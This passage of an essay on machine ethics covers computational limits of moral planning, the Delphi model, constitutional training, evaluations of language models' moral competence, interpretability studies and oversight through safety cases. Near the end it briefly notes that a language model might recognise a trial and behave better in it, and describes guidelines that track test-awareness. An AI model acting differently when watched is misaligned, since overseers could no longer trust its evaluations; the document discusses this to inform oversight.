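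It is much less clear that Graff's argument applies to a language model trained on a wide range of human writing. McDowell quotes the philosopher Stanley Cavell, for whom a form of life includes our shared sense of what is funny or outrageous, and of what counts as a rebuke or as forgiveness. People have written a great deal about these things, so a model that learns to predict their writing has plenty of evidence about how people generalise. It might acquire enough of their sense of similarity to learn from moral examples as they do.

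Graff's defenders could reply that the model has only learned from records of a form of life and has never taken part in one. Some of what participants know may also be missing from the records. For example, an experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to panic without ever having put the signs into words. This is a reason to expect gaps, especially in situations that people seldom write about, but it doesn't show that a model must generalise badly everywhere. Researchers have to test how such models behave to find out how serious the gaps are.

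### Too many plans

Stenseke shows that a consequentialist machine might be unable to decide in time even if all these difficulties disappeared and it could look up the exact moral value of anything it might do.

If the machine chooses one action from *n*, it needs only *n* values. If it can combine actions, it may need more, because the value of a combination may differ from the sum of its parts. Stenseke compares this with a salad bar, where you may love both pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes but hate them together. To be certain of finding the best salad from 30 ingredients, you would have to consider 2³⁰ − 1 combinations (more than a billion), which would take about 34 years at one per second.

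Actions have the further complication that their order can matter. Giving a patient a sedative and then asking for her consent is not the same as asking first. Here is how many plans a machine must compare if it cannot repeat an action:

| Actions available | At most two actions, order matters | Any number of actions, order ignored | Any number of actions, order matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 64 |
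| 10 | 100 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 400 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

At a billion plans a second, checking all the plans in the last entry would take about 210 years. The machine could easily handle 20 actions if it never combined more than two, so the length of the plans is a bigger problem than the number of actions.

Repeating actions over time has a similar effect, and the patient's responses add to it. With *k* actions at each step and *r* possible responses to each, *t* steps can unfold in (*kr*)^*t* ways, so doubling the number of steps squares the total. For the robot that chose among four actions every hour, with two possible responses to each, there are 512 possible courses of events over three hours, 262,144 over six and about 69 billion over twelve.

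Real machines also have to estimate what their actions will cause. Many do this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events affect the probability of which others. Working out exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is *NP-hard*. Most computer scientists believe this means no algorithm can do it quickly for every network, but nobody has proved it. Planning can be even harder when a machine sees only part of its surroundings. If it must also plan for an unlimited future, no algorithm can find the best plan in every case, however long it runs.

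Machines that follow rules or learn from examples do not entirely avoid heavy computation. A simple rule is quick to apply, but somebody had to choose it, and checking whether a better alternative exists can require that computation again. Some formal logics of obligation are also intractable. A trained machine may respond almost instantly, but finding a good rule during training can be intractable. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

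### Settling for less than the best

That conclusion depends heavily on the word "perfect". Stenseke concentrates on exact solutions, and his results mostly describe the worst case as problems grow. With four possible actions, comparing all 64 ordered plans is easy. A large problem can also be easy to solve if it has a convenient structure. For example, if 20 yes-or-no events form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, a suitable method can find the probability of the last event in roughly 80 steps, even though there are more than a million combinations of events.

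The same applies to planning. Suppose 100 possible states capture everything relevant about a patient at a given moment. The robot can then work backwards from the last hour, finding the best action for each state and reusing the answer whenever different histories lead to the same state. With four actions, two responses and twelve hours, this takes about 9,600 small calculations instead of 69 billion.

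Most people would also be satisfied with a robot that did well without finding the best possible plan. Stenseke replies that we would then have to decide how far short of the best is acceptable, which is partly a moral question. He also points out that approximation doesn't always make the problem easier, since even approximate answers are NP-hard to find for arbitrary Bayesian networks. Some methods work quickly if designers exclude probabilities close to zero, but in medicine those might include the chance of a fatal allergic reaction.

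These results do not by themselves support critics of the theory-first approach. The formal limits apply to anything that computes, including a nurse's brain if it computes, yet nurses regularly make reasonable decisions, presumably without comparing every possible plan. The results give a utilitarian another reason not to use her theory as a decision procedure, but she can still use defaults, rough estimates and trained habits.

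They also raise McDowell's problem in another form. A robot can plan quickly if its designers reduce each patient to 100 states, but someone has to know which facts those states should record.

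## What language models show about the dispute

A large language model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing, and its developers then train it further to give answers that people approve of. Nobody has to choose a hundred facts about each patient for it to track. If someone tells a current model that a widow refuses her tablet at the hour when her husband used to visit, it will probably mention grief. Its developers neither programmed a moral theory that produces this answer nor designed the model to copy human moral cognition. Because language models follow neither side's plan, they are a useful test of both.

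### Playing Go without a human mind

One defence of these models is that a machine can act well without working as people do. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, supports this by comparing two programs that play board games. Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through huge numbers of positions and scoring them with functions people had designed. Few observers thought it had any insight into chess. AlphaGo first learned Go with human guidance, and its successors learned by playing against themselves. Professional players began to study and adopt the strategies these programs found. Lu thinks it is reasonable to say that AlphaGo understands Go, although it simply picks the move that most increases its chance of winning.

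In the same way, Lu argues, a machine could have an ethics of its own if it could work out moral principles, intend to follow them, and revise them when they proved inconsistent, even if it did so differently from a human. But Lu denies that current language models qualify. They produce moral sentences by predicting the next word, and Lu says they cannot work out for themselves which principles to follow. On this view, rewarding a machine for good conduct teaches it only to earn more reward.

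This last argument would also imply that AlphaGo's successors do not understand Go, since they too learned by being rewarded, in their case for winning. Lu does not think this prevented them from understanding the game. How a machine acquired an ability is not enough to establish what that ability is.

A better reply from critics of the theory-first approach is that Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, so we can see that AlphaGo plays well without knowing how. The rules also cover every position it can meet. A care robot has no such guarantee, and the critics predict that a machine without the right capacities will behave well in familiar cases and badly in unfamiliar ones.

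### Delphi's 1.7 million lessons

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, was an early test of this prediction. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe training it to predict Americans' moral judgments of everyday situations. They combined four existing datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments. These came mostly from educated, white people in the United States who do small online tasks for pay.

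Jiang and colleagues began with a language model already trained to answer common-sense questions, because moral judgment often depends on knowing how the world works. For example, judging whether it is all right to tell a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing what a live wire does. They took their general approach from John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgments about many cases and look for patterns in them. They also hoped that training the model on other people's examples would limit the influence of their own moral views.

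Delphi's answers agreed with crowdworkers' judgments on 92.8% of the examples kept out of its training. GPT-4, a general language model from OpenAI, agreed on 79.5% without being given any examples. Delphi could also take account of context. It answered that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save a child is okay, and that killing a bear to please a child is wrong. The researchers tested this ability on 259 new situations they had written. When they added context to a simple situation, Delphi's answers always moved in the same direction as people's. The changes matched in both direction and size 74.5% of the time.

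Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy after training on fewer than 2,000 judgments, only a thousandth of the examples. This suggests that its earlier training on text and common sense had already given it much of what it needed. McDowell's pupil can learn from a few cases because she shares a way of life with her teachers, and Delphi's earlier training seems to have played a similar role.

Another result favours the critics' view that judgment comes before theory. Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi 100 training examples for each of several moral frameworks, including utilitarianism and deontology, and tested whether it could predict the verdicts that fit each one. It did better than the models it was built from, which received the same examples but had not been trained on the Norm Bank. Training on ordinary judgments thus made it easier to learn verdicts that fit a theory. But predicting those verdicts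 does not require applying the theory, since Delphi might have learned only what utilitarian answers tend to look like.

### What Delphi got wrong

Delphi's public failures began almost immediately. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it labeled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children okay, but spending $15 billion wasteful. Visitors easily prompted it to make racist and sexist statements, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. Delphi's developers also said it struggled with unlawful acts, and Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes their comment that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

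The critics would expect some of these mistakes. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of a query that people can reason through but Delphi may get wrong. People rarely discuss whether new jobs could justify genocide, so there is little text to learn the answer from, but someone who understands what is wrong with genocide does not need an example. Delphi also called it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people consider it unclean. This looks more like a gap in its knowledge, and an American who didn't know the custom might make the same mistake.

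To measure bias, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, and with about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed the statements to say that people *should* have these rights, the rate of disagreement fell to 0.2%, so Delphi had apparently treated some of the original statements as descriptions of the world as it is. Although Delphi had learned from examples, the researchers still needed a moral standard, the Declaration, to identify its errors. But a declaration of rights is not a normative theory, and utilitarians and Kantians can both endorse it.

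Jiang and colleagues then tried two repairs. For one version, called Delphi+, they selected about 78,000 queries from the public website, many of them about race or gender, and paid people to correct the answers. This reduced disagreement with the original statements to 0.7%.

The other version, DelphiHYBRID, adds rules. It splits a situation into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases of the whole, and adds verdicts from ten principles that the philosopher Bernard Gert proposed, such as "do not kill". It then looks for the set of verdicts with the least contradiction. Its accuracy rose by 3.7% on a set of provocative queries from the website, and fell by 2.0% on ordinary cases. A rule like "do not kill" is useful only to a program that can recognise a killing, and DelphiHYBRID relies on another language model to infer what a situation involves and what harm might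 follow.

In their reassessment, Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi is not ready to guide people's everyday decisions. They now favour systems that combine learned judgment with principles, as Rawls eventually did in his own method. Delphi partly supports both sides of the dispute, since its learned judgments needed correction from outside and the principles needed something learned to interpret the case.

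### Training on a written constitution

Delphi learned little beyond giving verdicts, but the general models that followed it could also discuss their verdicts and answer objections. In Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a researcher recalls that earlier systems performed so badly that even minimal moral competence seemed hopeless. He says this changed when developers began training models to follow instructions. Early work on constitutional training also impressed him, because it suggested that a model could do enough moral reasoning to improve its own behaviour.

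In constitutional training, developers write a document, called a constitution, that describes how they want a model to behave. The model drafts an answer, uses the constitution to criticise and rewrite it, and the developers train the model on the improved version. A model can also use the constitution to choose the better of two answers, and further training makes answers like the one it chose more likely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a long constitution in 2026.

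A constitution can be about ethics without committing a model to a normative theory. *Governing AI through character*, a critical study of Anthropic's public texts, points out that words such as "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" do not naturally form a consistent moral code and can conflict in a single case. Developers can ask for all three traits, and even rank them, without saying what makes an act right. Ross's list of duties is the closest match among the traditional theories, but he meant it to explain why acts are right, whereas a company can require honesty without giving such an explanation. A constitution would contain a theory if it stated, for instance, that the right answer is always the one that produces the most welfare.

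Even with that constitution, the model would work differently from Jeremy, which derives each verdict from its principle. Constitutional training uses the document to adjust the numbers inside a neural network, whose answers may or may not then involve reasoning from the document. Similarly, a nurse who has practised respecting refusals until it is second nature may do so without reasoning from a principle. Constitutional training is therefore a kind of hybrid design, in which written standards guide a system that has already learned a great deal from examples. It counts as theory-first only if the document states a theory and the model works out its answers from that theory.

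*Governing AI through character* raises a different concern, which it calls *moral compression*. To train a model, a company has to reduce many people's disagreements to a short principle, a trait name or a score. Two nurses might disagree about whether it is respectful to ask a patient a third time. Once somebody marks one answer as more respectful, the training data contain the ranking but not the disagreement. The study adds that the company's own judgments enter the process through its choice of principles, prompts and thresholds, before the model produces any output.

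Some defenders of ethical theory think models need more of it. In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, Yaacov (2025) complains that systems trained to imitate people's judgments are ethically shallow and ignore centuries of moral philosophy. He also thinks systems built on one theory are too rigid. He proposes a slow system that would generate and weigh arguments from several theories, then teach a faster system to act on similar judgments.

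Yaacov's example is Mr Johnson, a care home resident with severe cognitive impairment who fights off essential treatment and endangers himself and others. Concern for consequences favours sedating him at once, respect for his autonomy counts against it, and a virtuous carer would want to keep his trust. Yaacov's robot gives him just enough sedative to ease his distress, guides him gently and reassures him. Yaacov says that only deliberation across several ethical perspectives could produce this humane answer, but a good nurse might well do the same without consulting any of them. His proposal is a conceptual framework, so it provides no evidence that the deliberation would improve a machine's behaviour.

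### Telling competence from imitation

Fluent moral writing is poor evidence of moral competence, because people like it whether or not whatever produced it is morally competent. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* reports that participants rated a language model's moral evaluations as better than those people had written, even though they could tell the two apart.

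Julia Haas, who had earlier proposed training agents in gridworlds, addressed this problem with colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Haas and her co-authors call this the *facsimile problem*.

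Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, explained the proposals to UAB Reporter (2026), a news outlet of the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Language models have already learned the standard moral puzzles and what philosophers wrote about them, so researchers need new puzzles designed to elicit a familiar but wrong answer. They should also vary both the morally relevant and the irrelevant details of each case. For example, lying to your wife is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning her surprise party, so a competent model should change its answer when the party is added but not when the lie is moved from Monday to Tuesday.

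Models have often failed the second half of this test. The roadmap cites an experiment in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether they had to answer briefly in their own words or pick from a list. People's answers also depend on how a question is asked, but someone who reversed her answer about euthanasia because the question was multiple-choice would hardly seem to have a view on it.

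May believes that current systems lack moral competence and that future ones might have it. His caution about praising models is reasonable, but it also limits how confidently he can deny them competence, because if nobody yet has an adequate test, a model's failure to demonstrate competence does not show that it has none. Whether models are competent also depends on how competence is defined. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models do not have it, however well they answer.

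In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing what the critics care about. They tested whether models could identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a coherent judgment and notice when they needed more information. Most tests, they complain, give models a dilemma with its moral features already pointed out and score only the verdict. On standard dilemmas the models generally did better than ordinary people, but when Kilov and colleagues hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, several did worse.

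This supports the critics' claim that finding what matters is a large part of moral judgment, and that a machine can be bad at this part while being good at the rest. It does not show that language models must always be bad at finding what matters. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, some did better than others, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

### When the victim is your own child

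Several studies from 2026 test how a model's answer changes when one detail of a case is changed. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 language models on 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang is holding hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. They rewrote the dilemmas in up to three ways. One version spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and the third replaced strangers with people close to the agent, such as "your family". They asked about each version 60 times, varying the form of the question and the order of the options so that neither could explain the results.

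In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually chose to obey the rule. The rewritten versions made nearly all the models more likely to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that obeyed rules more strictly to begin with shifted about as much as the others.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People's verdicts shifted too, most when a family member was at stake (by about 12 points) and least when the benefits were made explicit (by about 8). Explicit benefits had the largest average effect on the models. A model could also agree with people about the original dilemmas without responding to changes as they did. GPT-4o mini matched people's verdicts on 65% of the original dilemmas, and an older model, OpenHermes, matched them on 35%. But when the suffering was made more vivid, OpenHermes's verdicts shifted more as people's did (a correlation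 of 0.61, against 0.50 for GPT-4o mini).

These results count against the idea that the models have simply memorised a verdict for each type of case. They are weaker evidence of moral responsiveness, because it is unclear whether a responsive agent should change its verdict in these cases. The vivid versions describe more screaming but the same outcome. A strict utilitarian would say that neither the screaming nor the hostage being your child should make a difference, though most parents would disagree about the child. Researchers can measure a model's sensitivity to context, but they cannot call it competence until they decide which differences matter.

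Sauter and Schirmer could also raise or lower this sensitivity by altering a model's internal activity while it ran, a technique called *activation steering*. They suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more. Railton had hoped that moral sensitivity would be hard to remove from a machine that used the same knowledge for everything else. The steering experiments suggest that someone with access to a model's internals can adjust at least one part of that sensitivity quite easily.

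### Reporting a friend

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) examined whether language models' moral judgments match their predictions of what people do and their own choices. In each scenario, someone witnesses a crime and knows who committed it. The crimes ranged from minor to critical, and the culprits from strangers to members of the witness's family. For each case, the researchers asked six models whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. The models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each answered all 1,296 prompts three times.

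All six models judged reporting to be right at median rates above 90%. They predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the culprit was a friend or relative. Their own stated choices were closer to their judgments of what was right than to their predictions of what people would do. For example, in a case where a witness's best friend was burgling a house, o3-mini judged it right to report the friend, citing justice, but predicted that people would not, citing loyalty.

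The researchers regard this gap as an inconsistency. They worry that models which can predict human loyalty but follow rigid rules when they choose may give people insensitive advice. But one can consistently predict that most people would protect a friend and think that they should not. We would think well of a nurse who expected her colleagues to cover up a friend's thefts from patients and reported the thefts anyway. If the models are too rigid, the fault must lie in their judgment that reporting is nearly always right, even when the crime is a shove in a hallway and the culprit is the witness's son.

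The experiment bears on the critics' point that someone can know the rules without caring about them. What the models said they would do matched what they said was right, which is the opposite of the psychopath's pattern. But the models had witnessed no crime and had no friends to lose, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would act. The question was also ambiguous. It asked what "you" would do, but the close relationship in the story was the witness's, so a model might reasonably have answered as a bystander. To find out whether a model would act on its judgment, researchers would have to give it something to do and a reason not to do it.

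### Looking inside a small model

If behaviour alone cannot distinguish competence from a good imitation, looking inside the model might. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, examined one small model whose internal workings are public. They gave it 54 moral prompts and used a tool called Transluce to list the artificial neurons that were notably active. Each neuron came with a description, written by another AI system, of what usually activates it. The researchers then counted the neurons whose descriptions mentioned ethics.

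These neurons made up about 5% of the lists in every group of prompts. In 31 versions of the trolley problem, the most active one typically ranked third in the list, compared with ninth for other dilemmas and for role-playing scenarios. Other highly ranked neurons had descriptions that matched details of the story's setting, such as levers and switches. Of the 31 trolley answers, 19 recommended intervening, one recommended against it and 11 gave no definite recommendation.

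Dasdan and colleagues suggest that the words of a prompt may determine which family of internal features dominates, and that the model answers within that frame. If so, changing the setting in morally irrelevant ways could change the verdict. They offer this as a hypothesis to test. They studied one model, kept one answer to each prompt, and did not check the descriptions of individual neurons on these prompts. They also did not alter any neurons to see whether the answers changed, so they cannot say what caused the answers.

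We can therefore infer very little from the 5% figure about how large a role ethics plays in the model. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and moral reasoning might be spread across many neurons whose descriptions never mention it. A high rank also doesn't show that a neuron affected the verdict, and Greene's brain scans had the same weakness.

Changing a model's internal activity gives better evidence. Dasdan and colleagues report that Yu and colleagues found directions in the activity of several models that correspond to moral concerns, and that pushing a model along these directions changed its answers. This shows that something inside the models connected with moral concerns can affect what they say, but not whether it does so in the right circumstances.

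The care robot discussed earlier might have learned to recognise either grief or drawn curtains. Researchers could write many cases in which only one of these is present, and check which one the model's answers follow. They could then look for an internal feature that is active when a patient is grieving, suppress it, and see whether the model stops suggesting company and goes back to suggesting reminders. If it did, and if suppressing a feature for curtains had no such effect, we would have good reason to think that the model was responding to grief. Dasdan and colleagues recommend a criterion of this kind, *mechanistic alignment*, which requires ethically relevant features to cause the model's decisions even when the setting and wording change.

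Such an experiment could never rule out a failure in a case nobody had thought of. We cannot rule out such failures in nurses either, though we know much more about how people tend to go wrong than about how language models do. The experiment also could not show that the model feels anything for the widow. But moral responsiveness depends on what an agent reliably detects and does, and experiments can provide evidence of that.

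### What each side can claim

Language models are a problem for designers who thought a machine would need a programmed ethical theory. They give sensible answers to a far wider range of moral questions than MedEthEx could, without anyone having to score the duties first. Developers have corrected them using crowdworkers' ratings, a declaration of rights, lists of rules and constitutions, none of which has to be a normative theory. Defenders of theory can fairly reply that these corrections were necessary and that someone had to decide what counted as an error.

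The models are just as much of a problem for the advice that designers should understand moral cognition before they build anything. Their developers did not wait for a science of moral judgment, and still cannot explain in detail how the models reach their answers. The models fit Railton's account of learning better. He thought that a machine might acquire much of its social understanding by predicting what people do next, and language models acquired theirs in a similar way, from predicting what people write next. They can predict that a witness will protect a friend, for example, which is the sort of knowledge he had in mind. He also thought that such knowledge would bring some concern for other people, but the models support this claim less well, since their developers rely on further training to make them considerate.

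The evidence so far is mixed on the critics' prediction about unfamiliar cases. Delphi failed on bizarre queries, and several later models missed relevant facts that were hard to find. But Delphi handled most of the new situations that its developers invented, and many models respond to changes in a story roughly as one would hope. It is also hard to establish whether a case is unfamiliar to a model trained on so much text.

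The studies of context, loyalty and neurons also gave the models a written description that already named the crime, the relationship or the number of people on the track. This made the task easier, as Mikhail's stories did for his participants. A robot that used a language model would still have to turn what its cameras and microphones record into the words that the model interprets so well.

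## Should ethical oversight wait for understanding?

The critics advise understanding moral cognition first and using ethics for oversight, but they leave unclear what to do in the meantime about machines people already use.

Ethical oversight means setting moral standards for a machine, testing it against them, and correcting or stopping it when it fails. The *strong reading* of the critics' advice is that oversight should begin only once people understand moral cognition. The *modest reading* is that oversight should begin now, but overseers should use what researchers know about how people and machines make moral judgments to design their standards and tests, and revise them as researchers learn more.

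The strong reading is hard to defend if taken literally. Researchers already need some moral standard to identify which capacities are moral, and it would be reckless for a care home to let a robot hand out sedatives unchecked until psychologists had finished their work. Defenders of the strong reading should say that the robot must wait too. But keeping it away from the sedatives is already a form of oversight, so they can reasonably postpone only its approval. On this version, good behaviour in tests is never enough to approve a machine for morally serious work, because somebody must also understand how it makes its decisions.

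### Why approval might have to wait

Suppose a regulator wants care robots to notice grief, and requires them to identify 95% of the grieving patients in a set of recordings with few false alarms. A robot that has learned to detect drawn curtains will pass if nearly all the grieving patients in the recordings drew their curtains and few of the others did. The manufacturer might raise the score by making the robot better at detecting curtains, and a regulator who doesn't know how the robot works would think it had become better at noticing grief.

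Passing a moral test also affects how people treat a machine. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), van Wynsberghe and Robbins warn that calling a robot moral invites users to believe it cares about them. They distinguish trust from reliance. We rely on a kettle and are disappointed when it breaks, but we feel betrayed when a friend we trust lets us down. They think anyone who asks the public to trust an algorithm must first open it to scrutiny, including the decisions its makers took and the alternatives they rejected. Certifying a machine's moral behaviour would encourage trust without this scrutiny.

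Herzog (2021), in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, is more concerned with what introducing moral machines too early would do to human morality. He imagines a chief executive who buys a "moral replica", an assistant that makes decisions according to her own moral views and so lets her make many more of them. The replica would not object to instructions that a human manager might question. Regulators could require such assistants to follow democratically approved norms, but Herzog doubts that this would work well, because it may be hard to tell when a business decision raises a moral issue and customers would press the seller to make exceptions.

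Herzog also imagines a "moral calculator" that helps people think through moral problems. Because employers reward speed, people would start accepting its answers without checking them, and would gradually stop thinking about any consideration it left out. He already sees a similar narrowing among researchers, some of whom define a moral agent as anything that does the right thing, regardless of how it decides what to do. If overseers looked only at outputs for long enough, the public might also come to think that morality is only a matter of producing the right outputs.

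Herzog accepts that the risks he describes are speculative. Professional codes and checklists can narrow people's thinking too, and hospitals use them anyway because they prevent mistakes. He does not object to scientific work on moral machines if researchers document its limits, and he opposes only the practical use of immature ones. As a view about approval, this is close to the strong reading. But he deliberately gives no exact definition of maturity, so a regulator who agreed with him would not know when to stop waiting.

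### Medicines that nobody understood

Medicine is a good precedent for overseeing something before understanding it. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't explain how it relieves pain until 1971. Since 1962, American law has required manufacturers to show in controlled trials that a new drug works, but not to show how it works.

Congress passed that law after the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies. Doctors noticed the pattern, and the German manufacturer withdrew the drug in 1961. Researchers did not identify the main protein through which it does this damage until 2010, and nobody thinks doctors should have waited for that discovery before acting.

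The history of medicine also shows the danger of measuring the wrong thing. Doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that were very effective at suppressing the extra beats. But in a trial of two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with about 1,500 patients, 63 of those who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of those who took a placebo.

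Someone who favours understanding first can rightly point out that doctors had judged the drugs by a misleading output. But the doctors also had a plausible theory of why the drugs should save lives, and only a trial that counted deaths showed they were wrong. Partial understanding can mislead people as badly as a poor test, particularly if they conclude from it that they no longer need a good test.

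The comparison between drugs and moral machines is weaker in some other respects. Everyone agrees that death is a bad outcome, but people disagree about whether a robot that reminded a patient three times was caring or intrusive. A drug has the same chemical composition in the trial and the pharmacy, whereas developers often retrain their models. A language model might also recognise a trial and behave better in it, which a tablet cannot do. The comparison supports overseeing machines by their results, but gives much less reason to think that passing a trial once is enough.

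### Safe robots without moral reasoning

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think we can avoid much of the difficulty by not building moral machines. They define an artificial moral agent more narrowly than most machine ethicists do, as a robot that reasons about moral matters without a person's input at the time and aims at more than safety. They reject all the usual reasons for building one. Supporters say that such robots are inevitable, and that they would prevent harm, cope with unforeseen situations, earn public trust and refuse immoral orders. Supporters also say that these robots would reason better than people and teach us about morality.

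They argue against inevitability on the grounds that a machine can work where lives are at stake without having a moral role. A program called Corti listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's breathing and speech whether someone is having a heart attack, but the operator still decides what to do. Similarly, a care home wants its therapy dog to be safe and reliable but doesn't expect it to reason about ethics.

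They take the same view of preventing harm. Lawn mowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people don't use chainsaws around small children. If a machine is too complex to predict, people can limit where it operates. AlphaGo's designers could not predict its next move, but this endangered nobody because it could only play Go.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are also sceptical about machines that refuse immoral orders. They describe a woman who has been drinking at home when her partner attacks her. She runs to her car, but it detects alcohol on her breath and will not start. A machine meant to prevent misuse has to distinguish it from legitimate use, and here that depends on information the car does not have.

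They agree with critics of the theory-first approach that people do not reason with ethical theories, so they think programming those theories into machines will teach us little about human morality. They recommend that manufacturers call their products "safe robots" and propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want oversight now but would delay approval of moral machines. Engineers can fit guards and sensors today without a theory of moral cognition, and a moratorium does not require one either. They want machine ethicists to give a good reason for building moral machines, so a complete explanation of how such a machine worked would not by itself satisfy them.

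An obvious weakness of the moratorium is that it depends on what sellers claim. A company could remove the word "ethical" from its brochure and sell the same robot. Likewise, people can ask general language models for moral advice whether or not anyone advertises them as moral reasoners.

### When safety is not enough

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that safety and moral agency are not alternatives. They agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, and they have no objection to Corti, because a person makes the decision. But they describe three kinds of case in which safety does not settle what a machine should do:

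- *The machine could allow harm by doing nothing.* A safe robot will not push you into a river, but it will not try to rescue you if you fall in.
- *One person's safety conflicts with another's.* A robotic triage nurse may have more patients than medicines.
- *Safety conflicts with another value.* If a patient refuses her tablet, a robot designed only for safety will try to make sure she takes it, and will ignore her right to decide.

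Formosa and Ryan think some machines in these situations should become artificial moral agents, but only where handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. Their main example is a self-driving car that must either hit several people or swerve and hit one, with no time to consult anyone.

Robbins later suggested keeping such machines in controlled surroundings, as a dishwasher washes dishes inside a box. Self-driving cars would have their own zones, without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that this would leave people everywhere else exposed to human drivers, who may be more dangerous. A car could also break down in front of another inside a zone, so the zones would not remove every hard choice.

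Formosa and Ryan also reconsider the woman whose car will not start. A simple breathalyser lock blocks her escape because it responds only to alcohol. They ask whether this is better than a machine that at least tries to judge what is right in her situation. I think this is their best reply, because van Wynsberghe and Robbins meant the example to count against moral machines, and it counts at least as strongly against a fixed safety rule. But it does not show that the more flexible car would judge well, since a drunk driver might get it to start by inventing an attacker.

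Their three kinds of case show that a machine may need a moral standard, but they don't always show that the machine must do the moral reasoning itself. A designer could program the care robot to accept every refusal and report it to the nurse. The robot would then respect the patient's right to decide without weighing it against anything, and Moor would call it an implicit agent. Someone would still have to decide beforehand that her refusal mattered more than the missed dose.

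A triage robot with no standard for whom to treat first will still treat someone first, perhaps whoever is nearest the door. If its owners postpone setting a standard until they understand moral cognition, the order of treatment will depend on whatever the robot's design happens to favour. The only way to avoid this is to delay using the robot as well, which also does moral harm if patients go untreated.

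Formosa and Ryan give another reason not to wait. Programs became expert at Go although people could not write down everything an expert player knows, and something similar might happen with morality. They also think that trying to build moral machines can teach us about morality, as the Andersons claim to have learned a new principle from MedEthEx. If so, a ban on building them would delay the understanding that defenders of the strong reading want. Herzog's distinction between research and practical use answers part of this objection. But researchers will eventually need to see how a robot behaves with real patients, which means using it under supervision before they fully understand it.

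Some forms of oversight hardly depend on the machine's inner workings. Formosa and Ryan discuss a proposal to make all users of self-driving cars pay a tax or buy insurance to cover the risks they impose on others. The law can likewise hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite, even though she does not fully control the dog. Such rules compensate victims and give owners a reason to be careful, but they do not help anyone predict whether a particular dog will bite.

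Stenseke (2022), in *Interdisciplinary Confusion and Resolution in the Context of Moral Machines*, recommends that the questions of what a machine ought to do and what engineers can build inform each other. When engineers dominate a project, they may replace a rich moral idea with whatever they can measure. Respect for a patient, for example, might become the number of refusals a robot accepted. When philosophers dominate, they may demand a quality nobody can define precisely enough to build or test, and in the worst case persuade politicians to impose an unjustified moratorium. His advice fits the modest reading well, because each side would revise its demands as the other learned more.

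### Safety cases for machines in training

Companies that train the most capable AI systems now face a version of this problem. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan define a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or use.

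OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea before a model is finished. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier reinforcement learning run. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* in The Indian Express, the guidelines are meant to make misbehaviour less likely, contain it and detect it, and they cover this kind of training but not deployment. Under the guidelines, developers would also track whether models recognise that they are being tested.

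Under the proposal, a colleague would write a dissenting report that looked for gaps in the safety case, and each of several senior reviewers could veto the training run, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published on a Chinese financial news site. These checks are useful because the people who train a model may be too ready to believe that it is safe. The reviewers would still work for the company, although auditors would have enough access to check the safety case.

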